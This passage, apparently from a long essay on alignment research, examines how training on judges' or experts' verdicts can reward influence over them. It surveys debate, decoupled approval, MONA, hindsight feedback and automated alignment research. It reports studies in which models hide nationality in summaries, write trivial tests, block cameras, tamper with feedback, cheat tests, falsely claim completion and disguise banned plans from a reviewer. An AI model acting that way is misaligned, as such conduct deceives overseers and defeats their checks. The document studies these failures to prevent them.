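| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 11.3% | 13.3% | 14.9% | −0.2 (not significant) |

On the puzzles, one-sided advice both helped and misled the judges. With Opus, wrong rejections fell from 21.0% of cases to 2.5%, but wrong approvals rose from 16.0% to 27.7%. A model trained on those verdicts would receive more reward for wrong answers than if the judge had seen no advice. Debate undid most of the increase in wrong approvals and kept wrong rejections below 1%.

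Two separate advisers that each argued for their own answer didn't match debate on the programming problems. Compared with a single adviser, the stronger Qwen pair gained 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant, and the weaker pair lost 5.6. The benefit of debate therefore seems to come from the independent check, not the extra computation.

The share of wrong answers that the critic endorsed is a rough measure of how often a model misses its own mistakes. It was 22% for Gemini, 27% for the larger Qwen model, 37% for the smaller one, 51% for Opus and 53% for gpt-oss. In the three pairs where debate helped, the judges scored within three points of the critic. They had largely adopted its verdicts, so they probably missed many of the same mistakes.

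Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checks what the critic reports. In one successful case, a program had to build a tree with a given number of nodes and total of subtree sizes. The critic pointed out that the total for n nodes is at least 2n − 1, but the program rejected only totals below n. The judge confirmed this and built a new test that exposed the mistake.

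In one of the gpt-oss debates, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when its input was 0. The judge approved the program with 99% confidence, wrongly claiming that it handled 0 separately. The gpt-oss judge had done its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. An AI reviewer produced these rates, and nobody compared its labels with a person's, but the drop is probably too large for modest labelling errors to explain.

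Further rounds of argument added almost nothing. In the pairs where debate helped, verdicts after the critic's opening statement matched those after the full debate 94–99% of the time. Developers may therefore get most of the benefit from a single critique, with less compute. But in theory, debate is powerful because many rounds narrow a dispute down, and these experiments give little evidence that models can use the rounds to do this.

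The benefit also shrank when the judge improved. When Qwen3.5-122B judged debates between its own copies, the gain over one-sided advice fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. Simplifying the original judge's instructions cut the gain to 7.3, because the original instructions had made the judge too suspicious of one-sided advice. In both cases, debate scores barely changed while scores with one-sided advice rose.

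An earlier experiment by the same group shows how much the results depend on the answer key. On BigCodeBench, another set of programming problems, debate appeared to raise the judge's rate of wrong approvals from 30%, when it saw only the answer, to 90%. Flaws in the benchmark were much of the reason. One problem asked for a series covering 1 to 10 January, including both dates, but its test required nine entries instead of ten. Debaters who read the instructions carefully failed the test, and a judge that agreed with them was marked wrong. The researchers reviewed all 1,140 problems and found at least one flaw in 57% of them.

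The proposed condition is still a hypothesis because the study covered only five pairs of models. The judges were AI systems, and every task had a checkable answer, unlike most questions that need a panel of experts. The researchers also didn't train any model on the verdicts, and such training would still allow blind-spot selection.

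## Training rules that stop rewarding influence over the verdict

Debate still rewards a model for swaying the judge and relies on an opponent to cancel that incentive. Developers can also change the training rule so that the model gains less from swaying anyone. They can stop updating the assistant, have experts rate a different action from the one that influenced them, reward each step on its own, or wait for the consequences before asking for a verdict.

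### Freezing the assistant

Suppose the hospital saves a copy of its model in January and has that copy write every briefing for the rest of the year. Let φ stand for the saved weights and θ for the weights still in training. A briefing now has probability π_φ(a | x, y), which doesn't depend on θ, so the assistance term of the gradient is zero. What remains is

∇J(θ) = E[ V̄(x, y) · ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ], where V̄(x, y) = Σ_a π_φ(a | x, y) · V(x, y, a).

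V̄ is the average verdict on an answer over all the briefings the frozen assistant might write about it. Training no longer favours slanted briefings directly, but the assistant reads the answer before it writes, so the answer still affects the briefing. If the assistant tends to summarise only the trials an answer cites, an answer that cites only favourable trials gets a favourable briefing. Training makes such answers more common, so the model learns to influence the doctors through the assistant's briefings.

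*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes a similar case in which a language model handled invented loan applications in two steps. The model first summarised the application, and a monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. It then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that the rewarded decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. The model could therefore score higher by covertly signalling nationality in the summary.

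In one version, the researchers rated each summary by giving it to a frozen model and scoring that model's decision. The model in training soon learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on that signal. The frozen model reacted to a gloomy summary as most readers would, though nobody had trained it to detect a signal.

Farquhar and colleagues also studied a model that made both decisions itself under ordinary reinforcement learning. Early in training, a frozen model given its summaries earned nearly as much reward as the trained model did. The trained model later pulled ahead because it had developed a code that it could read better than the frozen model could. Freezing the second decision-maker would have prevented this private code but not the cruder trick that came first. These results are only indirect evidence about panels,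 because the frozen model made decisions rather than advising anyone, and a doctor might notice a strangely gloomy briefing.

The assistant's errors can also outlast it. If the January copy never mentions a certain kidney trial, a December model trained on the doctors' scores may also omit the trial when that model becomes the next assistant, and a year of expert verdicts will seem to support the omission. Keeping the January copy would avoid passing the error to a new assistant, but the old copy may struggle to follow the answers of a much better model.

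### Rating one action and taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes *decoupled approval*, a training method in which the model can still influence its supervisor, but the action that caused the influence isn't credited for it. The model draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, a, and the supervisor rates the other, k. Training then makes k more or less likely according to the rating.

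Suppose an agent can either do its work, which deserves a rating of 1, or press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next rating the agent receives. It currently chooses each half the time.

| Action rated | Rating when the agent also takes that action | Average rating when the two draws are separate |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Pressing the button | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

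An agent rated on the action it has just taken learns to press the button, because pressing it adds 10 to the rating. If the action taken and the action rated are drawn separately, the extra 10 is added half the time whichever action is being rated, so working keeps its true lead of 1 on average.

The general proof takes two lines. Let δ(k) be the approval that k deserves and c(a) the distortion that a causes. The average update is

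E[ (δ(k) + c(a)) · ∇ log π(k) ] = E[ δ(k) · ∇ log π(k) ] + E[ c(a) ] · E[ ∇ log π(k) ].

The distortion splits off as a separate product because a and k are independent. Its second factor is

E[ ∇ log π(k) ] = Σ_k π(k) · ∇ log π(k) = Σ_k ∇π(k) = ∇1 = 0,

since the probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1. The distortion therefore drops out, however large it is. If the agent received ratings for the action it had taken, k would equal a, the distortion would rise and fall with the gradient, and the split would fail.

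The theorem requires the distortion to add the same amount to the rating of every action the supervisor might have been asked about. It also applies only to the average update. A single rating can still be off by 10, so the agent may need many ratings to detect a true difference of 1. To conclude that the agent will behave well, Uesato and colleagues also assume that the supervisor's undistorted approval is accurate and takes long-term consequences into account.

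The researchers tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world in which the agent's feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks. The agent can pick the blocks up and throw them, which changes the feedback. Its task was to collect small apples worth 1 point each, unlock a door and then take a large apple worth 10. They counted an episode as tampering if the stored feedback was ever more than 10 away from its true value.

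| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average points in the real task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent couldn't touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row suggests that a 6% rate reflects accidental knocks. Most of the improvement came before decoupling, from rewarding each action according to the supervisor's approval instead of the points that followed. Agents trained this way no longer sought out the blocks, although they still tampered when they came across them. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. With a second learning algorithm, Q-learning, decoupling cut tampering from 26% to 12%.

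The agent learned to shift each block a little at a time, which the detector missed, so trying to detect and penalise steering may fail. However, the experiment had only two runs per method, and the approval came from a network trained on the true rewards. A human supervisor would find it harder to judge an action that nobody had carried out.

### A style that raises its own scores

An expert panel can easily violate the theorem's main condition. Suppose doctors work with one of the model's answers and then score a second answer to the same question. Some answers are long and cite many trials, while others are short and give one clear recommendation. Without the first answer, the doctors would correctly score long answers 0.5 and short ones 0.6. But working with a long answer teaches them to expect citations, which raises their score for a second long answer by 0.3, to 0.8, and leaves their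 score for a short one unchanged.

If a share q of the model's answers are long, the average scores under decoupled approval are

0.5 + 0.3q for long answers and 0.6 for short ones.

Long answers score higher than short ones once q exceeds one third. As training then makes them more common, more doctors learn to expect citations, and the lead grows to 0.2. Below one third, training favours short answers and the problem fades. Decoupling still helps, because if the doctors scored the same answer they had worked with, long answers would get 0.8 and win from any starting point.

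Uesato and colleagues call an action like this *self-aggrandizing* because it raises its own ratings in particular. They suspect that decoupled approval might still work if the model chooses such actions rarely enough, as happens below the threshold in the example, but they haven't proved it. Even if they're right, a language model that already writes long answers most of the time would start above the threshold.

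Unlike the button, text can also distort the scoring itself. The doctors have to read the second answer to score it, and a confident false claim in that answer can mislead them as they read. Drawing the two answers separately doesn't cancel this distortion, because it comes from the answer being scored.

### Approving each step in advance

The improvement that approval alone brought in REALab is the idea behind MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with every reward that follows it. For step i of T, the update to the model is proportional to

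(r_i + r_(i+1) + … + r_T) · ∇ log π(a_i | s_i),

where r_i is the reward for the step, a_i the action and s_i the situation. MONA keeps only r_i, but adds to it the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later on. The overseer looks ahead, so the training process doesn't have to. Christiano's approval-directed scheme of 2014 had a similar aim.

For example, the hospital's model might work through six cases with the same panel. During the first case, it suggests a new scoring sheet that favours thorough answers. The doctors find the suggestion slightly out of place and take 0.1 off the model's score, but they adopt the sheet, and each of the model's next five scores is 0.8 instead of 0.5. Ordinary training credits the suggestion with −0.1 + 5 × 0.3, or 1.4. MONA credits it with only −0.1, so the model learns not to make it. This works even if the doctors don't realise that the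 sheet would bias their later verdicts.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings, giving MONA and ordinary training the same rewards.

In the experiment closest to the hospital loop, the model wrote part of its own marking scheme. It read a programming problem, wrote ten tests and then wrote a program to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for whether they covered the problem. The program's reward depended mainly on the share of the tests it passed. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model typically wrote one trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, every test used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and the program returned its input unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. Its measured reward was lower, but it did much better on tests that the researchers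 had held back.

In the loan task, ordinary training again led the model to hide nationality in its summaries. The MONA model scored about as well as anyone could without using nationality. When the researchers switched only the nationality on an application, the MONA model's score barely changed, while the ordinarily trained model's dropped sharply.

In the third setting, an agent was meant to push one of two boxes into a hole on a four-by-four grid. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent can earn more by blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes. Agents learned this trick under ordinary training but not under MONA. MONA also removed the trick from an agent that began by using it every time, so it must change what training reinforces rather than just keep the agent from discovering the trick.

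### One persuasive message

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent choosing a step under ordinary training can gain by controlling any later situation or reward, while under MONA it can gain only by controlling its present situation and the reward for the present step. That reward includes the overseer's approval, so the agent still benefits from making the overseer believe that the step will turn out well.

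This leaves the hospital with its original problem. If one overconfident answer raises its own score from 0.5 to 0.8, MONA reinforces it just as ordinary training would. MONA also reinforces the suggestion to use the scoring sheet if the model argues for it so well that the doctors approve at once. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't fix flattery within a single reply. They recommend combining it with methods that help people judge individual steps, and making each step no larger than an overseer can judge accurately.

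To approve a step in advance, the overseer has to predict its value, and might ask a stronger AI forecaster to do so. In the loan task, a good forecaster could notice the hidden nationality in a summary and correctly predict a high reward. If it reported only the predicted reward, the overseer would approve the summary without learning why it would score well. An assistant asked to predict a panel's verdict could go wrong in the same way, so developers should instead ask it whether the answer is right, and why.

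MONA also makes a model somewhat less capable, because the model learns only plans that make sense to people. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts took for a blunder and later called brilliant. No overseer would have approved it in advance, so a model trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it. If overseers judge plans well, a model can still outperform them, since people can often recognise a better plan than they could have made. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues didn't think MONA was worth the loss of ability for the systems of the time and proposed it for much more capable ones.

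In the experiments with the grid, the approval came from a policy already known to behave well. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced it with approval learned from examples. One simple classifier estimated how likely an action was to belong to the intended behaviour, and another estimated how likely it was to belong to the camera trick. The approval was the difference between the two estimates.

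| Approval | Episodes with the camera trick | Episodes with the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| Exact | 0% | 99.9% |
| Learned, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from the original team's released data. The learned version was trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most of its settings were run only once. An agent that usually fails has little chance to cheat, as Heath acknowledges, so the zero in the last row is almost no evidence of safety. The second classifier also needed examples of the trick, whereas MONA's main attraction is that it should work when nobody has recognised the trick yet.

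### Judging after the consequences

MONA's overseer has to predict how useful a step will be, and a persuasive model can distort that prediction. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) avoid the prediction by showing raters the consequences before they rate. The method is called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation because a language model simulates the consequences, so nobody has to wait for them.

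The main test used a shopping chatbot. For example, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution and has three to choose from. The chatbot can see their features, but the customer can't. The customer asks it questions, then buys one of the televisions or none. Under *immediate feedback*, the customer rates the chat right after this decision. Under *hindsight feedback*, the customer learns whether the purchase met the requirement before rating the chat.

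A chatbot that falsely promises 8K gets a good immediate rating because the customer expects a good television. After the hindsight step, the promise no longer helps. Formally, the immediate rating averages over the customer's beliefs about the world, which the chat has shaped, while the hindsight rating averages over the beliefs of a simulator that hasn't read the chat.

During training, a large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated both the customers and the outcomes. The researchers scored true benefit as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement. For a suitable product, they divided the lowest price of any suitable option by the price paid. These are the results for a smaller chatbot, Llama-2-7B, with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

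| Feedback used in training | Customers' rating | True benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate feedback produced a chatbot that customers loved but that usually misled them. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use two versions of another chatbot, Llama-3-8B, in ten shopping scenarios. The participants rated the chatbots from 1 to 5 before and after learning how their purchases turned out.

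| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Ratings given before the outcome did not usefully distinguish the two chatbots. This is strong evidence that people who give a verdict right after reading a model's advice can miss a large difference in quality. It is weaker evidence about experts, who can check a claim before they act on it.

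The method also misses some bad advice, because people don't see the outcome of an option they turned down. In the study with people, those who bought nothing learned nothing further. If a chatbot wrongly talked a customer out of a suitable television, the customer wouldn't discover the mistake, and their feedback wouldn't reflect it. Similarly, doctors can't observe how a patient would have responded to a treatment the patient didn't receive.

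### When the model simulates the outcome

Liang and colleagues argue that even the chatbot's own model can safely simulate the consequences, as long as it has no access to the chat. The model's assumptions about the world may be inaccurate, but nothing the chatbot says to a customer can change them, so the chatbot has no incentive to distort them. The table partly supports this argument, since using the chatbot's own model lowered the true benefit only from 0.18 to 0.12.

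Their argument deals with direct reward but not with inherited error. In their shop, a product list presumably settled whether a television had 8K resolution. Suppose instead that the hospital's model wrongly believes the standard dose of a blood thinner is safe for patients with failing kidneys, when 20% of them would bleed on that dose and 5% on a lower one. Because of this belief, the model recommends the standard dose and, when asked to simulate the patient's next month, describes an uneventful recovery. The doctors see a good result and score the answer highly, and the false belief becomes part of the next model. Hiding the conversation from the simulator makes no difference, because the error was there before the conversation began.

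If an earlier version of the model simulates the outcomes, the same error can affect both the model's advice and the simulated result, and doctors may trust a simulated recovery more than a mere claim. Liang and colleagues collected their feedback data from a simulator that the training didn't update, so they couldn't test whether errors build up when each new model simulates outcomes for its successor. A different company's model would be a better simulator to the extent that its mistakes differ.

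### Real outcomes as an outside anchor

Outcomes in real patients would expose the mistake. By the usual statistical standards, telling a 20% bleeding rate from a 5% one takes about 72 patients on each dose. The hospital would have to wait for the results, and it could hardly assign patients to a dose it suspected was dangerous just to train a model. If it used ordinary records instead, it would have to adjust for differences between the patients on each dose. Doctors may already give the lower dose to the frailest patients, which would make that dose look worse than it is.

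Farquhar and colleagues object to hindsight for a different reason. If approval depends on what happens after a step, the model can again gain by setting up later events, as it did with the frozen decision-maker in the loan task. They rank ways of forming approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest, the overseer judges whether a step would help in a plan the overseer could carry out alone. At the other end, the overseer watches the whole plan play out and scores the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. They would rather have the overseer approve steps in advance and deal with misleading single messages by other means.

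Which side is right depends on whether the model can affect the measured outcome. If a laboratory measures bleeding with a blood test that the model can't affect, the result is a sound check on the doctors' verdict. But if the model also writes the discharge notes and the hospital counts bleeds from them, the model can improve its results by describing a bleed as bruising. The outcome must also be the right one to reward. In the loan task, the rewarded decisions were biased by design, not because of anything the model wrote, so a model that followed them faithfully learned to discriminate.

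The hospital could partly combine the two approaches by collecting outcomes from patients treated without the model and showing them to the panel as general evidence about each dose. The panel would then approve or reject the model's recommendations before anyone acted on them. The model couldn't influence those records, and training wouldn't reward it for arranging later events. It could still write an answer that persuaded the panel to disregard the records, but the panel could at least check the answer against them.

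## Expert review of AI-written alignment research

Doctors on a review panel can check a model's answers against the records of patients treated without it. Experts reviewing research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend, have much less evidence to check against. Developers have begun using AI agents to do some of this research. The agents can produce far more work than people could repeat, so reviewers may need another AI system to summarise and criticise it. If developers then train the agents on the reviewers' verdicts, they create the same loop as in the hospital.

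In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute describe a possible future in which each generation of agents works with people on how to align the next, with people doing less of the work each time. Together they produce an *overall safety assessment*, which estimates the probability that the new agents aren't *scheming*, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal. If the estimate is high enough, developers deploy the new agents, which then help to write the assessment of their own successors.

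Bowkis and colleagues set aside the possibility that the agents sabotage the research. They argue that honest agents could still produce a convincing assessment that is badly wrong.

### What reviewers can check

Some research tasks, such as writing the code for an experiment, are *crisp*, meaning that experts reliably agree on whether the work is correct. Other tasks are *fuzzy*, because nobody can say exactly what makes an answer good. People still do some fuzzy tasks well, like recognising a bus in a photograph. The problem is fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, and Bowkis and colleagues think that alignment research contains many of them.

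Suppose an agent reports that extra training stopped a small model from lying. A reviewer can check the code and the statistics, but also has to judge how far the result applies to a much larger model that might lie in other ways. Nobody can safely test this by putting the larger model where it could do serious harm.

Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) sorts research by how people evaluate it. They judge "number go up" work by whether a score improves. In normal science, researchers interpret experiments and test their interpretations with further experiments. People can evaluate conceptual research only by thinking and arguing about it, and they never see the answer. Carlsmith considers the human record of judging conceptual research weak, citing the lasting disagreements in philosophy and futurism. A safety argument is partly conceptual even when every result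 in it comes from an experiment, because somebody has to combine the results into one estimate of risk.

Reviewers can also judge the process that produced a paper. They often have good reason to believe that a colleague is trying to get the right answer, and this makes up for some of what they can't check in the paper itself. Carlsmith notes that such evidence may be harder to get for an AI system.

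Whole fields of human science have been wrong too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and they abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiments and Einstein's 1905 theory. Physicists could recover from the mistake because they were free to keep testing. But a developer who wrongly concludes that a powerful model is safe may deploy it before anyone finds the error.

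### Errors that survive review

Bowkis and colleagues give four main reasons why errors could be harder to find in AI-written research than in human research. The most important for circularity is optimisation pressure. Training an AI on reviewers' approval leaves the errors they miss, which amounts to blind-spot selection.

Suppose a batch of papers contains 50 coding mistakes and 50 mistakes about what the results imply. Reviewers catch 90% of the coding mistakes and 10% of the mistakes of interpretation, and training removes each kind in proportion to how often reviewers catch it.

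| | Coding mistakes | Mistakes of interpretation | Caught in review | Missed in review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| After training | 5 | 45 | 9 | 41 |

Training has reduced the number of mistakes that reviewers miss by 18%. But the number they catch has fallen by 82%, so the research appears to have improved much more than it has.

The second reason is that agents may make mistakes that no person would, and reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Third, a solution for very advanced AI might depend on concepts that people can't understand. Fourth, agents that share weights and training data are likely to make the same errors. Bowkis and colleagues also mention that the volume of AI research could push reviewers to hurry.

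The evidence so far supports the part of this argument that says agents misreport their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues say many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. Their claim that errors will become harder to catch is a prediction, but the way selection works in the example is a good reason to take it seriously.

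### Five reviews and one assistant

Even if every paper is correct within its scope, experts can draw the wrong conclusion from the collection. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the next model isn't scheming. Together they would be reassuring if their evidence were independent, but if they all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave and that theory is wrong, all ten pieces of evidence could be invalid.

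Reviews can overlap in the same way. Suppose a safety argument has a 50% chance of being sound. A reviewer approves sound arguments 80% of the time and unsound ones 40% of the time, so one approval doubles the odds that the argument is sound. Five independent approvals multiply the odds by 2⁵, or 32, and raise the probability to 97%.

Now suppose all five reviewers read a briefing from the same assistant, which misses the flaw in one unsound argument out of three. When it misses the flaw, each reviewer approves with probability 0.8, just as for a sound argument. When it points the flaw out, each approves with probability 0.2. A single reviewer is exactly as accurate as before, because

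⅓ · 0.8 + ⅔ · 0.2 = 0.4.

The chance that all five approve an unsound argument is now

⅓ · 0.8⁵ + ⅔ · 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.109.

For a sound argument it is 0.8⁵, or 0.328. Five approvals therefore multiply the odds by about 3 instead of 32.

| Unanimous approvals | Probability the argument is sound, independent reviewers | Same, with a shared assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 80% | 73% |
| 5 | 97% | 75% |
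| 20 | over 99.9% | 75% |

Five reviews done with this assistant are worth about as much as 1.6 independent ones. Adding more reviewers who use it doesn't help, because even unanimous approval can't rule out that the assistant missed a flaw. One more approval from an equally accurate reviewer who hadn't used the assistant would raise the probability that the work is sound from 75% to 86%.

A reviewer who can follow the argument without AI help may be hard to find. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists the limits of people's expertise among five bottlenecks in human supervision. If nobody can follow the argument unaided, an unassisted approval is independent but provides little evidence that the argument is sound. Giving the reviewer a second assistant from another developer might then be better, even though its mistakes would partly overlap with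 the first assistant's.

Researchers have measured this kind of overlap among AI judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth with the formula

k / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ),

where k is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, though independent judges would have been expected to do this less than once. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.51, and using different model families or prompts didn't remove the shared errors. Human experts would bring knowledge of their own to a review, so these figures may overstate the overlap between five people with one assistant.

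Developers could correct for the overlap if they knew its size, but Bowkis and colleagues doubt that they would know it. Some links are obvious, such as two papers that use the same technique, but others are hidden in shared assumptions or in biases that reviewers have in common. Comparing papers two at a time may miss links that only appear among three or more. For example, when two fair coins are tossed, there are three facts to know, which are the result of each toss and whether the two match. Knowing one of these facts doesn't help predict either of the others, but knowing any two determines the third. The links can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that had assumed it couldn't would become unreliable at once.

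An agent could pick out a few key papers so that reviewers had less to combine, but they would then have to trust its choice. Debate can tolerate some errors by its judge, but it has no good way to combine overlapping evidence either.

### Deferring to AI advisers

If people can't check the whole assessment, they might let AI systems do it instead. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) considers nearly complete deference, in which AI systems do nearly all the work of developing their successors and also make the strategic decisions. The hope is that the first systems don't have to be perfect, only aligned and wise enough to make the next generation more so, and that each generation improves on the last. The post calls this a "Basin of Good Deference", after the mathematical term *basin of attraction*. This is a region from which a process always moves towards the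 same place, as a marble released anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom.

The argument has demanding conditions:

- The first systems must not be scheming, and their behaviour in tests must be a reliable guide to their behaviour afterwards.
- They need judgement roughly as good as that of top human safety experts, and must apply it to work that nobody can check.
- They need enough time to improve alignment before rival AI projects or other dangers force them to move faster.

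If the starting conditions already hold, Redwood Research puts the chance of success at perhaps more than 90% with about a month's lead. It also says that deferring in a rush would be hugely risky and that buying more time would be much better. Redwood is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but says that how it works is unclear and that reaching it might be very hard. People could keep some jobs, such as strategy, until later systems were ready for them.

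The idea goes back to Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017). An agent with a distorted version of its overseer's preferences would normally build successors that share the distortion. A corrigible agent, one that accepts and assists correction, would instead try to build successors that share the overseer's actual preferences. Even without identifying its exact mistake, it can infer that the overseer would want the mistake fixed. Christiano therefore expected corrigible systems to become more corrigible over time, and compared them to people walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than a balance beam.

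This was also part of Christiano's case for iterated amplification, since a corrigible team of model copies would try to correct any drift in its own values. But amplification starts from questions that people can answer without help, and full deference gives up that starting point. Christiano acknowledged that some small changes could still push a system out of the range where it corrects itself, and that corrigibility learned in training wouldn't protect against that training failing in new situations.

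Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, bases his criticism on such failures. He compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake but must promise that the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests soon expose leaks but don't show what salt and large waves will do, so the builders need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. The storm corresponds to the conditions an AI system faces after it has run many research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own goals.

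Gillen argues that repeated testing will fix the visible problems and then run "out of fuel". Suppose a system has 100 faults, of which tests can reveal 80, and developers fix half of the remaining visible faults in each round. After five rounds, two or three visible faults remain, along with all 20 hidden ones. The test results look excellent, but further rounds would fix almost none of the remaining faults.

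A corrigible system would try to report the hidden faults, but Gillen thinks it would usually be guessing about its future behaviour, much as the researchers are. The five reviewers face the same difficulty. Corrigibility is a good defence against deliberate steering by their assistant but a much weaker one against blind spots, because even a fully cooperative assistant can't report a flaw it hasn't noticed.

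One commenter asked why the system couldn't notice a problem as it arises and report it while it still wants to help. Gillen agreed that this could happen but expected many of the changes to be abrupt. He gave the example of people realising, usually all at once, that they don't endorse a habit. The commenter replied that people often take a long time to change the habit after that, and that those who lose their religion tend to do so in stages. Gillen accepted that the religious comparison was decent but still thought such changes would be messy and hard to catch.

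This exchange leaves the main question open, because people losing their faith is weak evidence of how an AI system's goals would change. Gillen considers the approach almost certain to fail. He bases that estimate on imagining faults that would pass every test, a method he grants can overstate the risk. He also agrees that better tools for inspecting models would improve the odds somewhat. The basin argument is most convincing for faults that a system can recognise in time, and nobody yet knows what share of the important faults those are.

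### Ten failures with a score

Carlsmith bases his hopes on research that people can test. He thinks much alignment research resembles normal science, which people have evaluated fairly well, and that companies have strong commercial reasons to solve the same evaluation problems in other fields. Agents that did good experimental work could then run many studies on how to supervise AI in harder areas, including conceptual ones. He is cautiously optimistic that this wouldn't first require major conceptual advances. If it did, and people needed a lot of AI help to make those advances, they couldn't get it from the trusted research agents they were still trying to build.

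The best evidence for the testable part is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a report by Chen, Wen and Kirchner that Anthropic published in August 2026. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of failure in small language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) and inventing unsupported claims. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score. They could see and build on one another's results.

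The score came from three to five public tests, or benchmarks, for each failure. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the share of the gap to a perfect score that the method had closed:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the score of the untrained model. Raising a score from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap. The researchers then took the geometric mean across benchmarks, which punishes uneven progress. Shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.40, and a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

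According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The chosen methods also worked on larger models and mostly remained effective in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, the agents' advantage over the best human proposal was only 20%. The agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the human proposals averaged 20%, but that contrast is misleading because it compares the best of many attempts with an average.

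The people also couldn't see their results and try again, while the agents made roughly 150 scored attempts per failure. Picking the highest of 150 scores favours lucky ones. If all 150 methods were equally good and chance typically moved each score by 3 points, the winner would look about 8 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They present the result as a case for dividing the work, with people choosing the benchmarks and refining what the agents find.

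The experiment is strong evidence that agents can do useful alignment research when somebody has already defined success. The agent had to write a short paper for each method, but the score depended only on how the trained model behaved, so a persuasive paper did not raise it. The benchmarks were an imperfect outside check, since AI models graded the answers on some of them and a method could still exploit what those graders missed.

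Written arguments did matter at one stage, before training began, when another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 checked each proposal against the rules. A later check found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to disguise a banned plan so that the reviewer would approve it. None of those eight reached the top three. Still, the agents had a reason to mislead the reviewer even though nobody was training them on its verdicts.

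Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because benchmarks, rather than open-ended human judgement, would decide whether a fix worked. They cite Bowkis and colleagues on the danger of relying on such judgement. No expert had to decide whether a safety argument was sound, with or without an assistant, and the researchers didn't train the agents on expert reviews. The results therefore can't show whether assisted verdicts would make a good training target for work that has no score. Another version of the report has the more accurate title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that agents in an earlier Anthropic project also outperformed people on a task with a numerical score.

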